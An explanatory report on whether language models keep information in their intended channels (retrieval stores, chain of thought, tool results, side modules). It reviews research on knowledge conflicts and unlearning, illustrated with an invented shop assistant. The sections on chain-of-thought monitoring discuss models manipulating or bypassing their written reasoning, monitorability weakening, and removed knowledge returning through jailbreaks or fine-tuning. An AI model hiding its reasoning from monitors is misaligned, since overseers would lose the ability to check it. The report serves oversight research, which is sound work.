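# Do Trained Models Keep Information Where Their Designers Intend It to Live?

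## What it means for information to live in one part of a model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Most of what it can state about the world comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Designers also give models other places to keep information, such as a searchable store of documents, a stretch of written reasoning before the answer, the output of a calculator or search engine, or a block of extra weights reserved for one subject. In this report, a channel is any part of a system that its designers meant to hold or carry certain information.

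A model can store information in places its designers did not intend. It can look up a fact in a database, as planned, and also hold a second copy in its weights. Often this doesn't matter, but if the database was meant to let the operator erase a fact on request, the copy in the weights defeats that purpose.

An online shop might have an assistant that answers customers' questions and looks up prices in a database. Real systems are similar. Merchants following the guidelines in OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce* send ChatGPT a full product feed about once a day and update it in between to keep prices and availability current. The sample record in OpenAI's *Product feed schema* describes a 350 mL blue ceramic mug, in stock at 18.00 US dollars. The example here uses that mug, but the shop and its problems are invented.

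### How training writes into the weights

When a model processes text, it turns the tokens into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes, called activations, depend on the input and do not outlast the conversation. The weights determine how each layer turns one set of activations into the next. A price that the assistant has just looked up enters through the input and exists in the activations, whereas a memorised price is stored in the weights, and the model can produce it even when the input doesn't contain it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) uses the standard terms "contextual knowledge" for what the input supplies and "parametric knowledge" for what the weights encode.

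Training adjusts the weights to reduce a single number, the loss. For a language model the loss on a piece of text is

L(θ) = − Σ log p(next token | tokens before it),

where θ stands for all the weights, p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over the text. Suppose the training data contains the sentence "The blue ceramic mug costs 18 dollars." If the model gives the token "18" a probability of 0.01, that token adds 4.6 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5 it adds only 0.7.

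The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its entry:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η · ∂L/∂θᵢ,

with η setting the size of the step. No term in this rule represents the designer's plan. Any weight with a nonzero entry moves, wherever it sits, and because the prediction of "18" runs through every layer, nonzero entries turn up nearly everywhere. So by default a fact in the training text pushes on the shared weights. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, describe ordinary pretraining in just these terms: the whole corpus goes into the parameters, on the unstated assumption that knowledge belongs there.

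A lookup relieves some of this pressure. Suppose the database row appears in the input just before the sentence about the mug, and the model has learned to copy from it, so it now gives "18" a probability of 0.95. The push on the model's score for the correct token has size 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, so it falls from 0.99 to 0.05. It doesn't reach zero, and the full push returns if the same price appears without the row, as it may in a customer review or an old catalogue.

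Later training updates can undo what a model learned from a passage. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traced memorised passages through the training of the Pythia models, a family of open research models. Updates from other text counteracted the learning of passages that the models recite word for word and caused forgetting, which explains why such passages have to appear many times in the training data before the models retain them.

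Designers can block an update by keeping the text out of training or by freezing the weights. They can also leave chosen tokens out of the loss, as *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) did with the values that its model fetched from a database. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced another technique, which masks the gradient so that a given text updates only chosen weights.

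### Four channels

A retrieval store is the most familiar channel. For example, when an office worker asks the company's help-desk assistant about parental leave, the assistant searches the staff handbook before it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named this design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their store held 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia. A retriever picked out the relevant passages and passed them to a text generator along with the question. The store was plain text, so people could read and edit it. To test the effect of replacing it, the team built one store from the Wikipedia of December 2016 and another from that of December 2018, then asked about 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between those dates. With the matching store, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders.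 When the team swapped the stores without retraining the system, it named 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders.

The chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. For example, a model asked to split a restaurant bill among five diners, one of whom drank no wine, writes out the sums before it gives the totals. In a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones while the model computes a token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the written tokens are the only route back to the early layers, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. The text serves as working memory that a person or a program can read.

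A tool result is whatever an outside program returns. A traveller asks whether to pack an umbrella, and the assistant calls a weather service and reads the forecast. Tools can also spare a model some memorising: *T1* (2025) contains a proof that a model with a tool for checking whether a + b = c need not memorise any of the table of sums. That is a result about what the model needs to store. It does not prevent a model from storing the table anyway. (The shop's price lookup belongs to two of these types at once, since the database is a store and the row that comes back is a tool result.)

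A side module is a set of weights added or reserved for one kind of knowledge. For example, a public chatbot and a vaccine laboratory could share one model, with the virology module switched off for the public. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built models with side modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The side module is the only one of the four channels made of weights, while the others reach the model as input.

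Designers mostly want to be able to update, delete and inspect the information in a channel, and to control who benefits from it. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, compares outside stores with weights on these points. Stores have explicit operations for adding, revising and deleting information, and they offer the strongest support for tracing sources, setting permissions and logging deletions. Knowledge in weights is harder to locate, and correcting it may take retraining. According to *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026), designers must also retrain or rebuild a side module to revise a fact compressed into it, so these modules are better suited to controlling access than to storing information that changes daily, such as a price list.

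Some designers want the information to move. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) trains a memory module on retrieved evidence so that the model can later answer without retrieval. In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) do something similar with image tools such as text readers and chart parsers. Before building their method, they found that during ordinary training with tools, the accuracy gained by using them peaked at 0.064 and then shrank to 0.036. They infer that the model had absorbed part of what the tools supplied, though nobody had intended this. Information leaks when it moves out of its intended channel against the designer's wishes.

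### Present, used, needed and exclusive

When people say that a model "gets its prices from the database", they may mean any of four things. Here is each one for the mug's price and its row.

- The price is *present* in the row if a person or a program can read it there at the time the model answers.
- The model *uses* the price from the row if changing the row, and nothing else, changes the answer.
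- The model *needs* the row if, with the row gone and nothing else changed, it no longer gives the price.
- The price is *exclusive* to the row if no method recovers it from the rest of the system any better than from a comparable model that never had it.

The last definition includes a comparison because mugs tend to cost about the same. A model that was never trained on data about this mug might still correctly guess that it costs 18 dollars, without containing a copy of the price.

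Need implies use, because deleting a row is one way of changing it, and use implies presence. None of the three implies exclusivity. Tests of use and need alter the row and check how the answer changes, usually under one way of asking. Exclusivity means that the information cannot be recovered from the rest of the model under any way of asking or by any other method, including retraining the model or reading its activations with a probe (a small classifier trained for the purpose). An experiment that only edits the row therefore cannot establish exclusivity.

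### One mug in four shops

Each shop below has the price in its database and a model that answers "18 dollars" on an ordinary day, so a customer could not tell the shops apart.

| Shop | Present | Used | Needed | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the model ignores the row | yes | no | no | no |
| B: the model uses the row and has memorised the price | yes | yes | no | no |
| C: deleting the row silences the model, but a copy survives | yes | yes | yes | no |
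| D: the row is the only copy | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In shop A the mug has cost 18 dollars for years, and old catalogues put that price into the training data. The shop raises the price to 21 dollars and edits the row, but the assistant still answers 18 because it was taking its answer from the weights. This is a context-memory conflict, where the input gives one value and the weights another, and Augenstein reports that models often ignore what the input supplies. The new price is exclusive to the row, yet the assistant doesn't use it, so exclusivity does not imply use either. Whether a model follows the row can also depend on wording. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models contradictory statements about world capitals and found that phrasing alone could shift reliance on memorised answers by up to 80 percentage points. A claim that a model uses the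 row therefore has to state which questions it covers.

Shop B's assistant passes the same test, answering 21 when the row is changed to 21. But when the database goes down and the assistant has nothing to look up, it answers 18. The residue is the information a model can still use with the channel switched off. Lewis and colleagues found some in their original system, which on one benchmark correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. When they gave its generator the opening "The Sun" without retrieval, it completed Hemingway's title *The Sun Also Rises* from its weights. Even a large gain from retrieval doesn't prove that the information is missing from the weights. Singh and colleagues let models retrieve from the text they had trained on, and the larger models still got 72 to 92% of the gain that came from retrieving unseen text, though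 training on a text doesn't guarantee that a model memorised it.

Shop C stops selling the mug and deletes the row. The assistant then replies that it has no price for that item, so the deletion passes the usual check. But when a customer asks the assistant to complete a line from an old catalogue, it gives the price as 18 dollars. The shop had trained its assistant to quote prices only after a successful lookup, and that training changed when the assistant gives the price without removing the price from the model. Something similar happens when developers try to make a trained model unlearn a subject. Cloud and colleagues summarise several studies in which fine-tuning on a handful of examples restored the lost ability, which suggests that the network still had the knowledge but had been bypassing it.

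The database model of Zhao and colleagues shows that a model can need its database and still keep some knowledge in its weights. Their larger model scored 58.1% on a test of completing factual statements, but only 38.5% with the database disabled. An ordinary model trained on the same text without lookups scored 52.0%. The larger model therefore needed the database for a good part of its score, though Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights. It is hard to know how much of the 38.5% comes from stored facts, because a model could guess some answers, such as "actor" for the profession of an Indian man born in 1968.

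The owner of shop D set the price this morning, after training ended, so no training text contained it and deleting its row removes it completely. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) aim for the same separation in *SILO Language Models*. They train the weights only on public-domain and permissively licensed text, and put copyrighted books and news in a store that the model queries when it is used, so that a publisher can have a work removed. This separation is fragile, though, because a public-domain court ruling in the training data may quote a book in the store. Similarly, if shop D later fine-tunes its assistant on its chat logs, today's price goes into the weights too.

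### Which claim each goal requires

Updating requires the model to use the row however a customer asks the question. A stale copy in the weights does no harm as long as the model always answers from the row, so shop B can change its prices safely until a lookup fails. The swapped-store experiment with world leaders is good evidence of use in this sense. It provides little evidence about residue, because when the system named a 2016 leader with the 2018 store in place, the answer may have come from the weights or from a passage that mentioned the former office-holder.

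Inspection requires more for some conclusions than for others. Use is enough to trace a wrong price back to a faulty row. Concluding from a harmless-looking chain of thought that the model did no harmful reasoning is a much stronger inference, and it requires exclusivity because it rests on what the text lacks. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks for which a model must think out loud from those for which it merely tends to. The first kind corresponds to need, but they note that even when a hard task forces some of the reasoning into the text, other relevant reasoning may not appear there.

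Deletion strictly requires exclusivity. If the row held a customer's home address instead of a price, shop C's failure to answer one question would not protect the customer, because a differently worded question could still retrieve the address.

For access control, the answer depends on who is trying to get in. Suppose the database also holds the mug's wholesale price, which only staff may see. If a customer simply asks for it, need is sufficient, because the assistant can't give the price once the shop withholds the row. If someone tries a thousand phrasings, or can retrain the model, the shop needs exclusivity, at least up to the amount of effort that person can make. To test whether switching a module off had removed an ability or only suppressed it, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the remaining model on 512 sequences from the forbidden subject, about half a million tokens, and measured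 how much of the ability returned. They chose that amount to represent an adversary with limited resources. They expect that much more data or computing power would produce some of the ability even in a model that had never trained on the subject.

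## Three views on whether design decides where information goes

Shop D's price was only in the row because its owner happened to set it after training ended. Most information is already in the training data, as the old catalogues are. Could an owner train the assistant so that the price stays only in the row even then?

Some researchers think training can assign information to a place (the assignment view). Others think information goes wherever it helps a model predict text, however the designer has labeled the channel (the pressure view). Still others think people can only test what depends on a given part of a neural network and what they can recover without it, so "where is it?" is the wrong question (the testing view).

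### The assignment view

A designer can't write facts into the weights by hand but can control what changes the weights, by choosing which tokens count towards the loss and which weights a given text may update. This view also assumes that weights store a fact only if gradients push them to. If so, when the designer keeps those gradients from reaching the shared weights and supplies the fact by another route, the fact will mostly stay on that route.

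For facts, the case comes from limited memory language models, a family that began with Zhao and colleagues' database model. The argument starts from a sentence about Napoleon's birth. That Napoleon had a mother, a birthplace and a birthday is general knowledge that helps with countless other sentences, so it is worth storing in the weights. The date and Ajaccio, the town, help with almost nothing else, yet they account for much of the burden of memorising. The training text therefore presents such specifics as if a database had returned them, and they are excluded from the loss. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, argue that this "stops the integration of knowledge into the parameters at the source", whereas attempts to remove a fact after training are brittle.

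Zhao and colleagues also argue that a model learns to look up a specific fact more easily than it learns the fact itself. If they are right, reducing the loss already favors using the database, as the designer intends.

For side modules, the example is gradient routing. Cloud and colleagues object that developers normally train networks on inputs and outputs and neglect their internal mechanisms. Their masks act only on the updates, so every part of the network still contributes to each prediction. They also answer the objection that anyone who can label the virology texts well enough to route them could delete them instead. They argue that labels always miss some of the relevant data, and that general biology overlaps with much of what a weapon-maker needs, so a filter strict enough to be safe would leave a model useless at biology.

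Cloud and colleagues think routing copes better with missed labels because of an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled virology papers first builds up features for viruses inside the module. When the model later processes an unlabelled news story about a flu outbreak, the module is active and already predicts much of the story. This leaves smaller errors, so the other weights learn little about viruses from it. A database row reduces the need to store information in the weights in the same way. The argument requires the module to be active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues saw no absorption in a rival design that ran only one module per layer at a time.

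*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, applies the same reasoning to the chain of thought. Much of a reasoning model's ability comes from the text it writes before answering. If training rewards the outcome and doesn't reward or penalize that text, the model has no direct incentive to keep misaligned ideas out of it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes a more active approach, in which an extra training stage rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This could make the text a better guide to the answer, but it wouldn't by itself show that the text contains all the reasoning, because a model can write an informative account of something it has also worked out internally.

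### The pressure view

People who hold the pressure view start from the same update rule. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed", the product of one simple optimisation step repeated with an enormous amount of computing power. That step lowers the loss by any available route. Designers can close the routes they think of, but the training data will contain others. On this view, a channel's label describes only what its designer hopes it will carry. Any route left open will carry information, and the problem gets worse as models improve, because more capable models get more out of each route.

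The model can still learn the mug's price in several ways. If the software that marks prices in the training text catches the catalogue entry but misses a customer review that mentions "eighteen bucks", the review counts towards the loss in full. Even if the software catches every mention of the price, the model can infer it from an unmarked sentence saying that a set of four mugs costs 72 dollars.

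This view is easiest to support with ordinary retrieval systems. Feldman and colleagues themselves describe a standard model with retrieval as one that searches outside documents but keeps factual knowledge in its parameters. Designers usually attach the document store to a model that has already learned its facts, and attaching it doesn't remove those facts from the parameters.

The most prominent recent case concerns written reasoning. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing", and gave three causes. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary of the text they meant to leave unsupervised. Second, models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.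 Third, better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. Only the third cause lets models bypass written reasoning. The first two make the text itself less trustworthy, which matters just as much to a person reading it but calls for a different remedy.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports that last cause. It links better no-CoT capability (what a model can solve without writing any reasoning) to lower perplexity in the base model and to some changes in architecture. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so pretraining is meant to lower it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) concludes that ordinary progress in pretraining makes models harder to monitor through their text. If so, a developer can't prevent this without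 giving up some of the improvement or finding a way to offset its effect on monitoring.

Architecture matters because it affects depth, which Hashim (2026) describes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* as how far a model can think in a single step of computation. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, reportedly passes its activations through the same layers more than once, which would give it more depth before it has to write anything.

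Pachocki supports the pressure view's premises more than its most pessimistic conclusion. He thinks the difficulties are "not necessarily insurmountable" and hopes to find ways to make the text more informative again. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that argued for monitoring that text. People can reasonably take different views of different channels, or change their minds about one as the models change.

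The claim that "any open path will be used" is also stronger than the update rule supports. A path carries information only while there is loss left to remove, and later updates may erase what the model learned from a single catalogue entry. The pressure view is better supported for facts that recur in many forms, and for skills such as reasoning that help on nearly every text.

### The testing view

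Researchers who favour assignment provide much of the support for the testing view when they describe the networks they want to replace. Zhao and colleagues say that an ordinary model spreads its facts and its command of language across billions of parameters, where the two are entangled. Cloud and colleagues note that it is very hard to identify the exact part of a trained network responsible for a task. They suggest this may be why models relearn a concept so quickly after the part that seemed to hold it is removed.

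Suppose a researcher deletes a group of weights and the assistant stops giving the mug's price. Those weights may have held the price, but they may equally have held what the model knows about mugs or about how catalogue entries end. If the assistant still gives the price, it may be using a second copy. Reading the price from some activations doesn't show that the model uses them to give the price, and changing the price by editing a layer doesn't show that it was stored there. Deleting, reading and editing could therefore identify three different places without any of the tests being wrong.

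On the testing view, knowledge is spread out and duplicated, and no single measurement can locate it. The useful claims are about dependence (what fails without this part?) and recoverability (what can someone get back without it, and with how much effort?). Recoverability needs its own test because a model's failure to produce knowledge is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to remove knowledge from trained models and lists work that brought it back with rephrased questions, with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and even with harmless fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

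Someone who holds the assignment view can fairly reply that all this describes networks that nobody tried to organise. A model built with a virology module from the start may not be tangled in the same way. The testing view allows for that, but the training recipe doesn't prove the result, so the builders still have to switch the module off and try to recover the virology knowledge. The testing view has two weaknesses. It gives a designer little advice about what to build, and a failed attempt at recovery rules out only methods no stronger than the one that failed.

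### Common ground

All three views assume that ordinary pretraining mixes facts into the shared weights, and that correct answers in normal use don't show where a model got them.

The assignment and pressure views are also closer than they seem, because both hold that the gradient determines where information goes. Pachocki's case for the chain of thought depended on removing a pressure to hide things, not on calling the text "reasoning". The two views mainly disagree about whether a designer can find and close enough of the other paths information could take, and whether those paths stay closed in a stronger model. Both can accept the testing view's standard of evidence, because saying that information is in only one place is already a claim about what someone can recover.

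### Where the views part

- *Which source wins in a conflict?* On the assignment view, a model trained to copy what the store returns should go on copying when the value is new. On the pressure view it depends on what training happened to reward. If the catalogues and the database both said 18 dollars throughout training, either source produced the right token and the loss never separated them, so nobody should be confident about what the assistant will do when the row changes to 21. The testing view offers only a procedure, which is to change the row and ask in many different ways.

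- *Does a copy stay in the weights?* Switch off the lookups and compare the model with a similar one that never saw the facts. If assignment worked, the two should score about the same. If the pressure view is right, the first should do better, above all on facts that appear in the training text outside the marked passages. On the testing view a clear lead would prove that a copy exists, but a tie wouldn't prove that there is none.

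- *Can reasoning skip the text?* The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, took the same line in January 2026 as Korbak and colleagues had the year before: standard architectures can't do long sequences of reasoning without writing them down. OpenAI concluded in November that models will become harder to monitor through their text as they scale. The two statements are compatible, strictly speaking. The Forum's covers only long reasoning in standard architectures, and OpenAI treats its measurements as imperfect proxies. What remains in dispute is how much reasoning fits in before a model needs the text, and how quickly that amount is growing.

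- *Do module boundaries hold when labels are imperfect?* When a filter misses a virology article, nothing blocks the article from updating the shared weights. Absorption implies that those updates will be small. On the pressure view they should add up, and more so in larger models, which learn more from each example. Shilov and colleagues give some support to both sides. They warn that, as models grow, even a little mislabelled text could be enough to produce a dangerous ability, but with their own stricter form of gradient routing they found that leakage shrank with size, though only in small models.

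- *Could an auditor tell?* A module built to hold virology gives an auditor a known part to switch off. Cloud and colleagues suggest monitoring it as well, since strong activity there would indicate that the model is using the knowledge. That would miss any virology stored elsewhere, which is exactly what the pressure view leads one to expect. Reading the chain of thought may not fill the gap: according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), tests before release indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Pachocki sees promise in combining the text with direct access to a network's activations. On the testing view, an auditor who finds nothing should report which prompts and probes they tried and how much retraining they did, because a claim that the information is gone extends no further than that.

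## When retrieved text or a tool result contradicts what the model learned

The most direct way to find out whether a model takes an answer from its input or its weights is to make the two disagree. A researcher first asks a question with nothing else in the input, so the reply has to come from the weights. The researcher then adds a passage or tool result that gives a different answer, asks again, and counts how often each answer comes back over many questions. In the mug shop, the answer from the weights would be 18 dollars, and the answer from the edited row would be 21.

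Many studies reduce the counts to one number, the memorisation ratio:

M = old answers / (old answers + new answers).

Suppose a model gives the old answer to 30 questions out of 100, the new answer to 50, and something else to the other 20. M is then 30/80, or 37.5%, because the other 20 answers aren't counted. According to *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), a low ratio can mean either that the model overrode what it had learned or that it never knew the answer. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked who had written various books, with no contradicting statement in the input, several of the smaller models got none right, so those models' near-zero ratios on the same topic were not evidence that they followed the input.

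### Why the early studies disagreed

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained T5 text-generation models to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They took questions that a model answered correctly and replaced the answer in the passage with another name, date or number. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the United States had fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. Models trained on Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on NewsQA, a collection of questions about news stories, did so up to 75% of the time.

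Most of this was memory of the training questions themselves. For a model trained on Natural Questions, M was 29.5% on the questions it had trained on and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in training. M also rose with model size. On familiar material, it went from under 15% in the smallest T5 model, with 60 million parameters, to at least 50% in the largest, with 11 billion. If anything, these ratios understate how strongly models favour a memorised answer over the passage, because the team selected questions that a model could answer when given the original passage. Some of the models that accepted the altered passage may have had no memorised answer to give instead.

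Poor training passages were part of the cause. When the retriever supplied them, the finished model ignored passages more often, presumably because it had learned that they often lacked the answer. Longpre and colleagues then added training examples with altered passages, which the model could get right only by reading the passage. M on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%, and accuracy on unfamiliar questions with unaltered passages rose by 4 to 7 points. The shop's catalogues and database always agreed during training, so a few examples where they disagree could teach the assistant which source to use.

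Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested eight general-purpose models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and took more care to establish what each model knew. They asked each question without context and had the model write its answer with supporting background. They then showed the model that background as evidence and dropped the question if the answer changed. For each remaining question, ChatGPT wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, M ranged from 1.7% to 15.8% when the models saw only contradicting passages.

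The wording of the passages accounts for much of the difference. Xie and colleagues also tested passages with swapped names, like those in the earlier study, and this time the same models kept giving their memorised answers. One such passage called London the capital of the USA but also mentioned the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C., as a careful human reader might well have done. This comparison is better evidence than comparing the two papers' headline figures, because the same models were given both kinds of passage.

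The models were less likely to accept contradicting evidence when the input also contained evidence for their memorised answer. With one passage on each side, M was between 43.0% and 65.4%, which the team describes as a strong confirmation bias. That description is too strong for some of the models, since a model with no memory of the answer would also split about evenly. The evidence of bias is better for GPT-4, which gave its memorised answer half the time (50.3%) even when two of the three passages contradicted it. The order of the passages also mattered. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, M was 33.3% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 82.8% when that passage came last.

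Real document stores often return conflicting evidence. If the shop's search returns both the edited row and a page from last year's catalogue, the catalogue page supports the price the model learned in training. A test that returns only the row would make the assistant seem to follow the edited row more reliably than it does.

### What current models do with a contradicting passage

Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that researchers had been comparing results from different situations. The paper distinguishes cases where a model only reads a contradicting document, has already given its own answer, or has instructions that specify which source to use. In the experiment, five models answered 450 PopQA questions. Each contradiction was a short, confidently worded sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film, with none of the leftover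 clues that reveal a swapped name.

When the sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the model answered the question first and then saw the sentence, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. But the follow-up message also said that a new source disagreed, so the drop could be due to that warning, the earlier answer, or both.

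When models had answered before seeing the contradiction, they were also less likely to accept it if the subject was well known. Llama 4 Maverick accepted 84.6% of contradictions about obscure subjects and 53.8% of those about famous ones. Jeripity Venkata takes this as a sign that facts a model encountered more often in training are harder to override. That is a reasonable reading, but popularity is only an indirect measure of how often a fact appeared in training, and the model may have been guessing about an obscure film in the first place.

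Instructions had the largest effect. When told to answer only from the document, all five models nearly always followed it. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. So at least one model usually followed a single false sentence even when explicitly told to ignore it.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied the task while keeping the underlying knowledge the same. They used questions with more than one defensible answer, such as what carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, and recorded the answer each model gave consistently across several wordings. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, plausibly contradicted it, or contradicted it absurdly, for instance by attributing the grooves to a dance party. They tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and GPT-5.2.

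In one task, the models had to answer from their own knowledge and ignore a passage they were given. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% when it plausibly contradicted it and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. In another task, the models had to answer from the passage alone, and GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. In both tasks, the source GPT-5.2 was supposed to ignore affected its answers. Contradictions made little difference when the models only had to copy out a sentence. Stronger instructions changed the scores but not the overall pattern.

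How a model uses its context therefore depends on the task. In the copying task, information passes from the context to the output more or less unchanged. When the model has to interpret the passage, what it learned in training also affects the result. Sun and colleagues also found that models relied more on the passage when they were asked to explain themselves or when the passage was repeated. This helped when the passage was supposed to decide the answer and hurt when it wasn't.

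Small changes to the text around a contradiction can matter as much as the contradiction itself. Phrasing strongly affected the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, as earlier sections mentioned. When the team replaced the one-line false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 became more likely to give the false answer, which agrees with what Xie's team had found about coherent evidence. Fouilhé's team also tested the effect of placing unrelated text between the false statement and the question. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, 128 tokens of prose about plant cells raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. The same kind of padding lowered that share in some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, by as much as 28.2 and 38.8 points respectively.

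Larger models in this study tended to rely more on memory, as the larger T5 models had. The correlation between size and the share of memorised answers was 0.53 over all the models and kinds of fact. But larger models had also memorised more of the answers to begin with, which explains part of this trend. Fame predicted reliance on memory less consistently than in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. In 17 of the 31 models, memorised capitals were more likely to prevail over contradicting information when the country was frequently mentioned, but the largest model, Qwen3-32B, did not show this effect.

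### Does instruction tuning make models ignore their input?

In *Context-Parametric Inversion* (2024), Goyal and colleagues reported that instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests and suitable replies, can reduce the model's reliance on context. One might expect the opposite, since the training is meant to help the model respond to what a user supplies. In the shop's case, the training that makes the assistant polite and helpful could also make it quote old prices.

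In the best recent check, Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions (post-training is the stage that includes instruction tuning). The Instruct versions of Ministral-3 gave memorised answers 20.9 percentage points more often than the base versions, averaged over six kinds of fact, and 41.4 points more often for world capitals. But the Reasoning versions gave them 5.0 points less often, and post-training reduced memorised answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3.

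The 2024 finding therefore still describes some models, but it isn't a general consequence of instruction tuning. The comparison covers models only before and after the whole tuning process, which combines many kinds of data and reward, so it can't show which of these makes the difference. Someone who wants to know how a particular assistant behaves has to test the finished version, because results from its base model, or from a related model trained for another purpose, could be misleading.

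### Familiar details help a model read

Memory can also affect an answer without supplying it. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about the introduction of each of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics. They then made ten altered versions of every article by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept the text coherent, so if an article reported fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the replacement numbers also had to add up.

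The article on the Apollo programme, for example, becomes one about an invented space programme. A model's weights contain no memorised facts about that programme that could conflict with the article. If the model reasons only from the text it is given, it should do equally well on both versions.

Tighidet and colleagues tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several open models of different sizes. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the altered details, all nine did significantly worse with the invented versions of the articles than with the real ones. The largest reported drop was 15.7 points. Scores fell most on questions that called for inference, by around 10 points, and less on arithmetic questions. When models failed a question in the invented setting, they rarely gave the real article's answer, which suggests that recalling that answer instead of reasoning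 doesn't explain most of the drop.

It is unclear whether familiar details help a model keep track of who did what or are just easier to read than invented names. The open model GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points on questions that only required finding a detail in the text, as much as it lost on the reasoning questions, which gives some support to the second explanation. Either way, the weights contribute something that a count of old and new answers would miss, because most of the wrong answers are neither the old answer nor the new one. A test on well-known products may also overstate how well a shop's assistant reads the entries for little-known ones.

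### Tool results mostly override memory

A tool result reaches the model as text, like a retrieved passage, but it carries signs of authority because a program returned it in response to the model's request. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test how models handle tool results that contradict what they learned. They controlled whether the tool was right, arguing that it isn't enough to count which source a model prefers, because preferring the tool helps when the tool is right and hurts when it is wrong.

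The benchmark has 542 factual questions with short, verified answers, such as names and dates. Each model must first give its best guess without the tool. It then sees the same question with a tool result supplied by the researchers, which may be correct, incorrect but plausible, an error message, or absent. Combining these four conditions with three wordings of the instructions gives 6,504 test cases. The researchers tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: a base version of Llama 3.1, and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral. The alternative wordings left too few usable questions for the base model, so the rates below cover only the four instruction-tuned models.

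| Model's own answer | Tool result | What the model should do | What the four models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | incorrect | keep its answer | kept it in 6.5–17.1% of cases |
| incorrect | correct | follow the tool | followed it in 86.0–93.1% |
| incorrect | incorrect | reject both and report the conflict | repeated the tool's answer in 78.4–86.0% |
| either | error message | decline to answer | declined in 73.9–99.5% |

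A program that copied every tool result would score 0%, 100% and 100% on the first three rows, and the models' scores are not far from that. The models do decline after an error message, which shows that they can detect an obvious failure, but this didn't carry over to plausible wrong answers. Gemma declined in 99.5% of the error cases but kept its own correct answer in only 9.2% of the conflicts.

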